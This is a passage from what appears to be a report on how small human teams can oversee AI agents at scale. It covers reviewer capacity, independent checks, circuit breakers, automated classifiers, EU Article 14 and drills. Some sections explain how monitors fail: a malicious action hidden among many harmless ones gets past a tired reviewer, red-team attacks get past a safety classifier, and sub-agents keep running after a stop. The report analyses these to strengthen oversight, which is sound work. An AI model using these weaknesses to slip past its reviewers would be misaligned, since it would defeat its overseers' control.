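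The experiment is an imperfect model of professional work because the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do and only the pilots could press the buttons. With 48 crews of each size, it could also have missed a modest benefit from adding a second person. Still, both people had the same aid and screen, as reviewers of software agents often do.

*Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021) reports an observational study of hospital nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine to children. The nurses nearly always made the required double-checks, but only about 1% were independent. In most, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer, and these primed checks did not measurably reduce errors compared with a single check. Because the study was observational, it can't rule out a small benefit, but it does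 show how easily a second check can lose its independence.

Two people may also divide the work instead of duplicating it. In the robot experiment by Whetten and colleagues, one member of a pair commonly searched for mines while the other looked for bombs, and pairs who specialised more found more mines. Specialising is a sensible way to increase output, but it leaves only one person watching each robot, so an assessor should not count such a pair as two checks.

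### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The US Navy's investigation, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), compared the data the ship's Aegis combat system recorded with what the crew reported.

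| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported by members of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A civilian code | A military code associated with F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,000 feet near the launch | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Higher, and increasing |

About seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the launch of the missiles. The captain had roughly three minutes and 40 seconds to decide after first learning of a possible threat, while also directing the surface battle.

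The crew had reason to expect an attack because intelligence reports had warned them that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. An operator then reported the military code. Investigators thought he had probably left his equipment trained on the airfield, where it picked up a signal from another aircraft. Once someone announced "F-14" over the ship's internal voice circuit, others treated it as established. One of them then reported that the aircraft was descending, although the system recorded a steady climb. Investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious distortion of data to fit what people already believed.

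Several people repeated the same identification, which may have sounded like several pieces of evidence, but most of them had got it from the same report. This common-cause problem is especially dangerous because each repetition makes people more confident without adding information. Professional pilots have made similar mistakes in simulators. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions sometimes "remembered" expected cues that had not been there.

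Shared expectation may not fully explain the crew's error. Gary Klein, in *Sources of Power* (1998), describes how the system changed the airliner's track number during its approach and gave the old number to a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received accurate data about the US aircraft instead of the airliner. If that happened, the crew's shared tools misled them more than their expectations did. Adding people who used the same circuit and track number would have helped little under either explanation.

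Some people doubted the identification. An officer on the *Vincennes* called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged him. The captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* judged that the aircraft was not a threat. But nobody had to resolve the doubt before firing. Two altitude readings taken a short time apart, under the correct track number, would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, and there was time to take them. Time pressure makes this kind of check less likely because it pushes groups towards quick agreement, according to *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*.

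An unlimited right to stop would also have carried risks, because a captain who waits for every doubt to be settled may lose the ship. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the crew failed to defend the ship in time. When delay is this dangerous, a doubt should probably trigger one quick check of the original data, with a fixed time limit.

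### AI systems as members of a group

An AI system could be a useful group member if it makes different mistakes from the people. In *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 sets of physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written medical cases with five language models' diagnoses of the same cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians or models, and than groups of only physicians or only models. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of errors.

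Physicians and models worked separately, and their answers were then combined statistically. The experiment therefore supports adding an AI system's independent answer, but it doesn't test what happens when physicians see that answer first. The cases were also written descriptions, which suit language models better than a patient who must be examined.

A second model adds less reliability if it tends to make the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger, more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. An organisation that uses one model to check another's actions should measure how often both fail together.

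Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment allows a rough estimate of dependence between a person and an AI check. Rearranging THERP's formula gives:

a = 1 − (share of the first check's misses that the second catches / share of all faults that the second catches)

The testers caught 13.6% of commands overall but only 5.2% of those the classifier had missed, so a is about 0.62, above THERP's high level. The lower rate is based on only six catches, and the true value of a could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.85. The testers did not see the classifier's verdicts. Reviewers who see an approval might depend on it even more.

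Several agents can also put social pressure on a person. In *Multi-Agents Are Social Groups* (Song and colleagues, 2025), participants discussed social issues with either one AI agent or several. The agents gave the same arguments in both cases, but participants felt more pressure and moved further towards the agents' position when there were several. These were matters of opinion, so the experiment didn't measure errors. But if five copies of an agent endorse an action, a supervisor may feel outnumbered even though the other four add nothing to the first copy's judgement.

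Agents don't reliably pool information among themselves either. *HiddenBench* (2025) tests AI agents on 65 tasks, including an adaptation of the Stasser and Titus task. Groups of agents with divided information got 30.1% right, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all of it, and larger groups did worse. Groups using GPT-4.1 failed in the same way as human groups, even when researchers changed their instructions. Newer models may do better, but having one agent read every log and report to one reviewer may work better than a meeting of 50 agents, provided the reviewer can check the report.

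Few experiments have examined live discussions between several people and several agents, and Hemmatian and colleagues say the understanding of such mixed groups is in its infancy. According to their review, an AI adviser that everyone consults has the kind of concentrated influence that leads human groups to agree on errors. The benefit that Zöller and colleagues found probably depends on collecting people's judgements before they see the machine's.

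### Keeping judgements separate, and what it costs

Each reviewer can record a verdict and a reason before seeing anyone else's, including the AI system's. This takes perhaps half a minute, and reviewers need to talk only when they disagree. If two reviewers each wrongly stop 5% of harmless actions independently, they disagree on 9.5% of them. At 21 referrals an hour, that is about two disagreements. Discussing each for two minutes would take eight minutes of their combined working time per hour. The junior reviewer should speak first, so that the senior reviewer's view doesn't influence the answer.

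Preparation can also bring out facts that only one person knows. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* reports that people mention more such facts if someone asks them to recall relevant information before a meeting. Making people feel accountable may help too, but it is hard to do by instruction. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to create that feeling had no significant effect.

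A second judgement is more useful when the two reviewers use separate sources of information. One could read the agent's summary while the other inspects the state of the service directly. The table compares arrangements for the invented group, assuming that each reviewer misses 20% of wrong referrals and that anyone may stop an action. A normal review takes three minutes, and a direct inspection takes five. The group's three members each spend 70% of their time on reviews, which gives a total of 126 minutes of reviewing an hour. The dependence levels are also assumed.

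| Arrangement | Working time per referral | Agents the group can supervise | Wrong referrals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3 minutes | 21 | 20% |
| Two with the same summary, high dependence | 6 minutes | 10 | 12% |
| Three with the same summary, high dependence | 9 minutes | 7 | 7.2% |
| Two with separate sources, low dependence | 8 minutes | 7 | 4.8% |

On these assumptions, two people with separate sources miss fewer faults than three with the same summary, and the group can supervise the same number of agents. The two may still miss the same faults, because both sources may take their data from one faulty sensor. Since inspection takes five minutes, both reviewers must start within five minutes to decide by the ten-minute deadline, or within three if the reversal takes two minutes.

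Few groups have time to do this for every referral. If the invented group gave a second three-minute review to one referral in five, it could handle 35 referrals an hour, from 17 agents. It would have to choose the riskiest referrals, because a second review takes as long for a routine restart as for a database deletion.

An explicit right to stop lets someone act on a doubt without first persuading the others. It also saves time when a fault is real, because that person doesn't have to wait for the slowest colleague before pausing an agent. With the response times assumed earlier, one person takes longer than ten minutes to respond 7% of the time. If the group waits for all three people, and their times vary independently, at least one takes that long 19% of the time. The drawback is false stops, so a stop should normally be a short, reversible pause while somebody checks the original data.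 Where pausing is itself dangerous, as it was for the *Vincennes*, the group has to agree beforehand how long one person's doubt can delay the decision.

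## Choosing what to change when a limit is exceeded

The invented group exceeds more than one limit. Its three people receive 100 referrals an hour but can review only 42 if they are to have spare time, some of their responses come too late even when no other referrals are waiting, and tired reviewers miss many faults. Fixing one problem can make another worse, so an assessor should first check the group's records to find out which limits it is exceeding.

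| What the records show | Limit that fails | Remedies to consider | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals wait longer and longer | Volume | Refer fewer actions, group them, or review whole plans | A second reviewer for every referral |
| Nothing is waiting, but responses still come too late | Time | Delay or pause the process, or authorise an automatic protective action | Longer reviews |
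| Reviews finish in time but let faults through | Reliability | Add independent checks, or make actions reversible | Pressure to review faster |

### How many actions to refer

A review is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it costs. For any one kind of action, let p be the chance that it is wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate, L the loss that stopping it would prevent, and t the time a review takes. Measuring both L and t in minutes of work, the group should refer the action if:

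p × c × L > t

With a 1% error rate, an 80% catch rate and a three-minute review, review saves time only if L is more than 375 minutes, or just over six hours of work. Restarting the wrong server might waste ten minutes, so reviewing every restart takes more time than it saves, but losing a customer database could set work back by months. If reviewers don't have time for every action that passes this test, they should start with those that save the most time per minute of review. Estimates of p and L will be rough, but deletions and restarts differ so much that rough figures are enough to rank them.

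The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, although every additional referral may lower it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models that effect. In the model, a program gives each of 125 proposed actions by a coding agent a risk score and refers those that score above a threshold. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews and then gradually tires. After ℓ reviews:

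catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's catch rate falls to 50% by the 50th review and stays at 20% from the 65th on.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the program refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
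| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest when software agents refer only some of their actions to a human reviewer. Referring too many tires the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive, while referring too few lets dangerous ones through unreviewed.

Turan says this result comes from a model, not a study of people. It follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers. The best shares in the table are also no guide to other systems. Turan chose mostly hard cases and labelled two-thirds of them as needing approval or a block, whereas only 1% of the invented group's actions are wrong. When most actions are harmless, the best share is probably much lower.

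An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's model, if the program refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it refers only 26%, the attacker gains nothing until there are about 100 harmless actions.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument without assuming fatigue. When the number of reviewers is fixed, checking every case leaves less scrutiny for each. It recommends concentrating on fewer cases, but acknowledges that it has no measurements of reviewers' time, review depth or missed defects.

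### Reducing the invented group's referrals to 42 an hour

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because people cannot approve every step as agents take on longer tasks. The invented group could base its rule on whether it can restore the earlier state within five minutes, whether a mistake could affect more than one server, and whether the agents have taken this action before.

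Specific questions like these are safer than an instruction to refer "risky" actions. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions in three roles. It called 87 safe in its pragmatic role but only 45 in its cautious role. If people differ as much, the number of referrals will depend on who interprets "risky".

The figures in the next table are invented.

| Kind of action | Referrals an hour now | New rule | Referrals an hour afterwards |
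|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse, affects one server | 40 | Software decides, and people check a random 1 in 20 | 2 |
| Reversible, affects many servers | 30 | People review plans of three steps each | 10 |
| Hard or impossible to reverse | 18 | The agent waits for approval | 18 |
| New to the agents | 12 | The agent waits for approval | 12 |
| Total | 100 | | 42 |

The group can now keep all 50 agents instead of cutting back to 21. In exchange, 38 small actions an hour go ahead without a person seeing them. At a 1% error rate, about three of these will be wrong in an eight-hour shift. Under the old arrangement, the queue was so long that people would have reviewed most of them too late anyway.

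The 16 random checks each shift can reveal whether the rule has become too lenient. If the error rate among these small actions rose to 20%, a shift's sample would have a 97% chance of including at least one error. If the rate rose only to 5%, the chance would be 56%, so the rise might go unnoticed for several shifts.

If 30 actions an hour have to wait for approval, reviewing them late no longer causes harm. With a mean wait of 1.6 minutes and a three-minute review, the agents together lose about 138 minutes an hour, or 4.6% of their working time. Urgent actions, such as moving data off a failing disk, also have to wait, so the group needs a way to review these first. If people start approving requests without reading them to get agents moving again, the group is asking for too many approvals.

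If a plan takes five minutes to review instead of three, the ten plans add 20 minutes of work an hour and raise utilisation from 70% to 81%, so an assessor should count minutes of review as well as referrals. But people seem to scrutinise plans more than single steps, since Anthropic's users reject plans much more often. A reviewer can also spot a danger in a plan that no single step shows. In one of Turan's examples, an agent reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file.

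Approving a plan protects the service only if the agent keeps to it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing down in advance what an application's agents may do and having separate software enforce it, so that nobody has to rely on the agents to restrain themselves. In the invented group, such software could block any step outside the approved plan and refer it to a person. If it often blocks steps, the plans are probably too vague.

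People can also approve similar requests as a group, such as requests to restart 12 servers after the same update. This saves time, but reviewers can easily overlook a server that should not restart. If they spend no longer on 12 requests than on one, they are probably not checking each server.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would let an organisation relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable. This is sensible for actions that are easy to reverse but riskier for deletions, because even a long error-free record is weak evidence that an agent will never make a serious error.

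### Gaining time

Slowing the agents down reduces the number of referrals, but each wrong action still becomes irreversible after ten minutes. To give people more time to respond, the group has to delay when actions become final. With the response times assumed earlier, making a deletion final after 20 minutes instead of ten would cut the share of late responses from 7% to 0.9%. But this may also delay the action's benefits, and staff who find the wait annoying may look for ways to avoid it. A growing number of exceptions would suggest this.

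Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds it, they recommend slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. If the overload is permanent, pausing sacrifices a lot of the agents' work. To get from 100 referrals an hour to 42 by pausing alone, the invented group would have to stop 29 of its 50 agents. Pausing is better suited to a burst of referrals, provided that the agents don't all restart together and cause another.

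A pause also has to reach everything the agent has started. Reid and colleagues warn that when somebody stops an agent that has delegated work, its sub-agents may keep running unnoticed. They recommend passing the stop on to the sub-agents and giving each sub-agent a time limit in case the signal fails.

When people cannot respond in time, they can authorise an automatic protective action in advance. They decide what triggers it, what it does and who may restart the system. Suppose software checks the service after each action and pauses the agent if the check fails. If the check wrongly fails after 1% of sound actions, the group will have about ten unnecessary pauses an hour. Requiring two failures in a row would reduce this to about one every ten hours, if the false failures are independent. But each agent acts only about every three minutes, so waiting for a second failure would use nearly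 a third of the time available.

Frequent false stops are easier to notice than protection designed for the wrong danger, but staff are tempted to respond by switching the protection off. If the protection is designed for the wrong danger, staff may not notice until an emergency, as happened in the Iberian blackout.

### Circuit breakers in share markets

Circuit breakers pause trading automatically when prices move too far, and US exchanges have used them since the late 1980s. After the crash of May 2010, US regulators extended them to individual shares. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down replaced this rule. It blocks trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band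 for 15 seconds.

Regulators also tightened the rules for the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither pause applies near the end of the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The older rule required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the drop in the 2010 crash was slightly smaller than that.

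The 7% rule halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March the index still closed about 12% down. A pause is meant to give people time to think and cannot remove a good reason to sell, so that fall does not show that the halt failed. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, but the exchanges were reviewing their own rules, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts.

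The main objection is that traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt may sell as it approaches, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam described it in a theoretical paper in 1994, and *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, later found it in another model.

China's experience in January 2016 is consistent with the theory. Its new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The two limits were so close that anyone who wanted to sell after the pause had reason to hurry. On 7 January, prices reached the second limit within minutes of the pause ending, and regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. Investors also had other reasons to sell that week, so this doesn't prove the theory.

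Software agents that can detect a coming pause might behave similarly, for example by rushing to finish their tasks. This is speculation, but an organisation can check it by comparing how fast its agents act just below the trigger with their normal speed.

### Making up for unreliable reviews

An independent second check catches some of what the first reviewer misses, but it takes time. Suppose the invented group adds a five-minute direct inspection of the service for each of the 18 actions an hour that are hard to reverse. This adds 90 minutes to the 126 already spent on reviews. The total of 216 minutes exceeds the 180 that three people have in an hour, and the group would need six people to keep utilisation below 70%.

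If the two reviewers almost never disagree, one is probably copying the other.

Making actions reversible lets the group recover from some mistakes that reviewers miss. The group can keep deleted data for a day, try a new setting on one server first, or save the old configuration. Suppose 10 of the 18 hard-to-reverse actions are deletions, and keeping the data for a day makes them safe enough for software to decide. This saves 30 minutes of review an hour. Directly inspecting the other eight takes 40 minutes, so the total is 136 minutes and utilisation is 76%, slightly above the working limit.

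Storage costs money, and privacy law may require the organisation to delete some data permanently. Reversal also gets harder as other agents build on the mistake, because undoing a wrong setting can erase an hour of good work that depended on it. Reid and colleagues add that an organisation cannot reverse a commitment or data transfer to another organisation on its own. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollbacks and emergency stop switches may not work for agents that take irreversible actions or operate in unfamiliar situations. A backup can also turn out to be useless if nobody has tried to restore it before it is needed.

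### Automated review

Software can review every action without tiring, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But it missed 11% of them, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out.

Anthropic lets agents read files without a check by the classifier. Agents may also edit files inside the project unchecked, because version control, which stores earlier versions, makes those edits easy to review. The classifier examines most other actions in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, then a slower stage reasons about the flagged action and decides whether to block it.

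| Anthropic's results | Harmless actions stopped | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic accepts more misses to avoid stopping as many harmless actions. Of the 958 actions an hour that the invented group no longer refers for review, the two stages together would stop about four harmless ones. The fast filter alone would stop about 81, more than the three people could review even if they did nothing else. False alarms increase with volume, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a 1% rate produces 10,000 of them in a million harmless actions.

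Anthropic keeps most of its false alarms away from people by returning a blocked action to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. The user takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. When a classifier refers an action to a person, it should give the evidence as well as a risk score. Otherwise, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewers must either repeat the investigation or accept the score without checking it.

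In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as permitted by the user. For example, asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history. The user would know this immediately, which is a good reason to let a person decide when permission is unclear.

Software may also repeat the same mistake whenever it meets the same kind of case, and an attacker can search for such cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier at Anthropic's request, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The miss rate on these artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but the new version missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught. An organisation therefore has to look for misses among the actions its classifier allowed, since the classifier's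 reports won't show them.

### The argument that more checks mean less understanding

Even with a good automated check, an organisation can approve actions that nobody understands. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) use the title phrase for an irreversible action that nobody had both the authority to approve and the capacity to understand. They compare the number of decisions that need approval with the number people can properly verify, as the utilisation calculation does. While reviewers can keep up, they can examine the work and reasonably answer for it. Once they fall far behind, the organisation still records a name against each approval, but this no longer shows that anyone understood the action.

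Many software teams respond to failures by adding automated tests, which Romanchuk and Bondar argue can make the problem worse. A test result is much quicker to read than the code, so busy reviewers check more results and read less code. They gradually become less familiar with the code, which further reduces their capacity to review it. After an accident, the reviewer cites the tests, which may have relied on the agent's own report that it had finished.

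The paper is a conceptual argument about responsibility. It has no data and does not show that additional tests let more faults through. A test that catches a dangerous command prevents harm even if the reviewer does not understand the code. Romanchuk and Bondar also describe a threshold at which review suddenly stops working, but they do not measure it, and the habituation studies described earlier suggest a more gradual decline. The paper's most useful warning for an assessor is that approval records look the same whether or not anyone read the code.

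Romanchuk and Bondar see three options, all with drawbacks. An organisation can limit the agents' output to what people can verify. It can make somebody responsible for a batch of decisions or a whole system, and accept that this person will not have seen each decision. Or it can let the system act by itself and accept liability as an organisation. The invented group could choose different options for different actions. For example, one named person could be responsible for the restart rule and its results, and an individual reviewer for each deletion.

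### Decisions to keep with people

People's time is best spent on rare, new and irreversible actions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers cannot test for every failure in advance, because agents are built to work out for themselves how to do a task. Rules and classifiers are therefore least dependable in situations their designers did not foresee. A person may know something that is not in any log, for example that a customer is in the middle of a product launch. An organisation can also hold a person to account for a decision, but an AI system, as Reid and colleagues point out, cannot answer for its actions.

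However, people are also poor at finding rare faults and lose skills they seldom use. Keeping a person in charge therefore gives weak protection if that person has only three minutes, an agent's summary and no recent practice. The invented group's new rule makes agents wait, so reviewers can take longer when they need to. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving a share of ordinary decisions for people, so that they keep the skills they need for difficult ones. If reviewers approve every unfamiliar action without asking a question, the group is probably getting little from their judgement.

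When waiting is more dangerous than acting, such as when a fault will spread within seconds, people have to make the decision beforehand. They can still decide which protective action to allow and when to restart the system afterward.

### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. An ordinary online service like the invented one would probably not be covered. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online version of the text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

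- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. According to an explanatory passage of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator.

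These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Systems | Date from which Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

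Most high-risk systems in use before these dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

### Whether the duty can be met at high volume

Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context, but does not generally require a person to approve every output. An organisation could probably comply by having people review plans, check samples and stop agents when necessary. But people can override a bad action only if they notice it in time. A stop button would be of little use to a group with more referrals than it can review, because most problems would reach a person too late.

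The two-person rule leaves less room for interpretation, because it applies to every match an organisation acts on. Suppose a system produces 100 matches an hour and each person needs three minutes to verify one. Verifying each match twice takes ten hours of work per hour of operation, so 15 people would have to be on duty to keep utilisation at or below 70%. An organisation with fewer people would have to act on fewer matches.

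Even with 15 people, the second check may add little. Article 14 requires separate verifications but does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. An organisation could therefore have two names on every record but hardly any independent checks, as with the hospital nurses' double-checks.

An organisation seems able to meet the general duty at high volume if it limits what agents can do without approval and refers no more cases than its reviewers can handle. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work by themselves. Some organisations may therefore prefer a nominal reviewer to a slower system. The European Commission must issue guidelines on applying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and these could clarify how much agent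 activity can go unreviewed before oversight is no longer effective.

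## Testing whether the people can intervene in time

Under its new rules, the invented group should be able to keep up with its agents, but its approval records can't confirm that it does. If the three people approve all of a shift's 336 referrals unread, the log contains 336 approvals. If they catch every fault, it contains about 333 approvals and three rejections, but doesn't show whether they rejected the right three. To find out whether the people are catching faults, an assessor has to give them cases whose correct answer is already known.

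### What to measure

The catch rate matters most, but reviewers can raise it by rejecting more, so an assessor also has to measure false stops. If the fresh observer in the earlier signal-detection example became more willing to object (c = −0.5), the share of signals caught would rise from 84% to 93%, but false alarms would rise from 16% to 31%.

The assessor should also keep the whole distribution of response times, and count every case in which nobody responded as late.

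A crew can also get the right result without understanding the situation, for example by pausing ten agents when only one is faulty. Asking the crew what state the system is in gives some idea of how they would handle the next fault.

### Planted faults in live work

The cheapest method is to add known faults to ordinary work. Many airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat. The software immediately shows whether the item was inserted, and if it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. The inserted images also make threats more common, which should help screeners notice real ones.

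*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Some screeners got easier images than others by chance, so a short record is a poor measure of a person's performance. Scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 images per screener, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual, which took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the period.

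Detection of the planted images improved over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. They also had no measure of false stops, because the system counted all the bags screeners rejected, and many of those broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

Planted images can also be too easy. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the false item lay at an unnatural angle to the things around it, which made it easier to spot. This raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Excluding images of uncluttered bags had a much larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 points. A smuggler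 would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the normal detection rate overestimates how many real threats screeners would find.

An organisation can test reviewers of software agents in the same way. It replaces a referral with a dangerous one and blocks the command whatever the reviewer answers, as Anthropic did in its experiment. It then reveals the test and presents the original referral. Each test takes about three minutes of a reviewer's time. Some of the faults should be in long, untidy plans and others in one-line commands, to avoid the airports' problem with simple bags.

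### Freezing a simulation to ask questions

Planted faults show whether people stopped an action but not what they knew about the rest of the system. The engineer Mica Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure that knowledge. Situation awareness is what a person perceives of a situation, understands about it and expects to happen next. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, an experimenter using SAGAT freezes a task at unpredictable moments, asks the person about all three, and compares the answers with those of experts who have full information.

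In a flight-simulator study, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants answered 38 questions during six freezes of up to five minutes each. They had to turn away from the displays to write their answers. A supervisor of the invented group might be asked which agents are paused, why the queue is growing, and which server will run out of capacity first. The simulator's record provides the correct answers.

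The main objection to freezing the simulation is that it interrupts the task. The simulated deadline stops too, but people gain time to think, and a question about one server may prompt them to watch it afterwards. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids the freeze by asking one question at a time while work continues. It also records how long the person takes to answer, though people may put off answering until they have time. Each question still gives a busy supervisor another request to deal with.

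Neither method transfers easily to live work. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* reports that interruptions make SAGAT difficult to use in real traffic, and that the technique detects differences better when the questions come at random times. In *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a questionnaire appeared on military staff's screens at two fixed times a day during an exercise, and people who know when questions are coming can prepare for them.

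A good situation awareness score also doesn't prove that a crew is in control. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies and found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. An older review by Salmon and colleagues, *Situation awareness measurement*, concluded that no valid and reliable measure yet existed for military command and control, where many people and systems share the work. An assessor can use the questions to find out why a crew missed a fault, but should judge the crew's control by what it stopped and when.

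### Full simulator trials with real crews

A full trial tests the crew, displays, procedures and software together. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) describes how the regulator's staff review such trials for nuclear plants. It is non-binding guidance and is still in use; a companion document the NRC published in January 2026 refers to the same edition.

Much of the guidance is meant to stop a plant's owner from making the test too easy. The people who run the test must not have designed the system. Crews should be ordinary licensed operators, not instructors or known good performers, and should not have rehearsed the scenarios. The trials should include the smallest permitted crew. Neither textbook accidents nor scenarios the owner expects to go well should dominate. The NRC also wants scenarios with night work, heavy workload, and a sudden rush of signals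 after a quiet spell.

The owner has to decide in advance which measures determine a pass and what score each requires. Other measures only help explain the results. If a crew fails one of the deciding measures, the owner must resolve the problem before the NRC's staff will accept the design. The guidance also calls for a margin of error, because performance may vary more in real operation than in the trials.

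For the invented group, an organisation would need a working copy of its service, which makes this method expensive. Agents built on language models may also act differently each time. Replaying recorded actions gives every crew the same test, but recorded agents can't respond to what the crew does. Live agents can respond, but they will give some crews a harder test than others. An assessor could use recordings to compare crews and live agents to check whether a stop command works.

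Not every arrangement justifies this expense. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) lets the agency's staff adjust the depth of their review for new kinds of reactor. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, the depth depends on a design's safety significance, its novelty and its effects on human performance. By the same reasoning, agents that can delete customer data need a more thorough trial than agents that restart test servers.

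### Unannounced drills

Crews in a simulator know they are taking a test. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, auditors also tested screeners without warning by trying to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the items in 79% of nearly 1,200 tests, a lower rate than for planted images. The gap may have more to do with difficulty than with surprise, because the odds of finding an item in the hardest tests were only about an eighth of those in the easiest. Screeners who did well on planted images also found more of the real items, which is good evidence that planted images measure a relevant skill.

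Each screener in the analysis had only two or three of these tests in four years. That is enough to assess the checkpoint as a whole but not any one person.

In a drill for the invented group, a manager could make an agent on a spare server start breaking its rules at 4 a.m. The crew would have to notice the alert, log in, find the agent and stop it. Unlike a test on a copy of the service, the drill shows whether the alert reaches anyone and whether the crew's passwords and stop commands work. The drill can do real damage if other agents react to the fault, so somebody who knows about it has to watch and be able to end it. Everyone also needs an agreed phrase that means "this is a real emergency".

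After many drills, people may assume that a real emergency is another drill. Buser and colleagues describe a similar risk at airports, where screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may assume that a bag is safe once the software reports no planted image in it.

### How many faults a test needs

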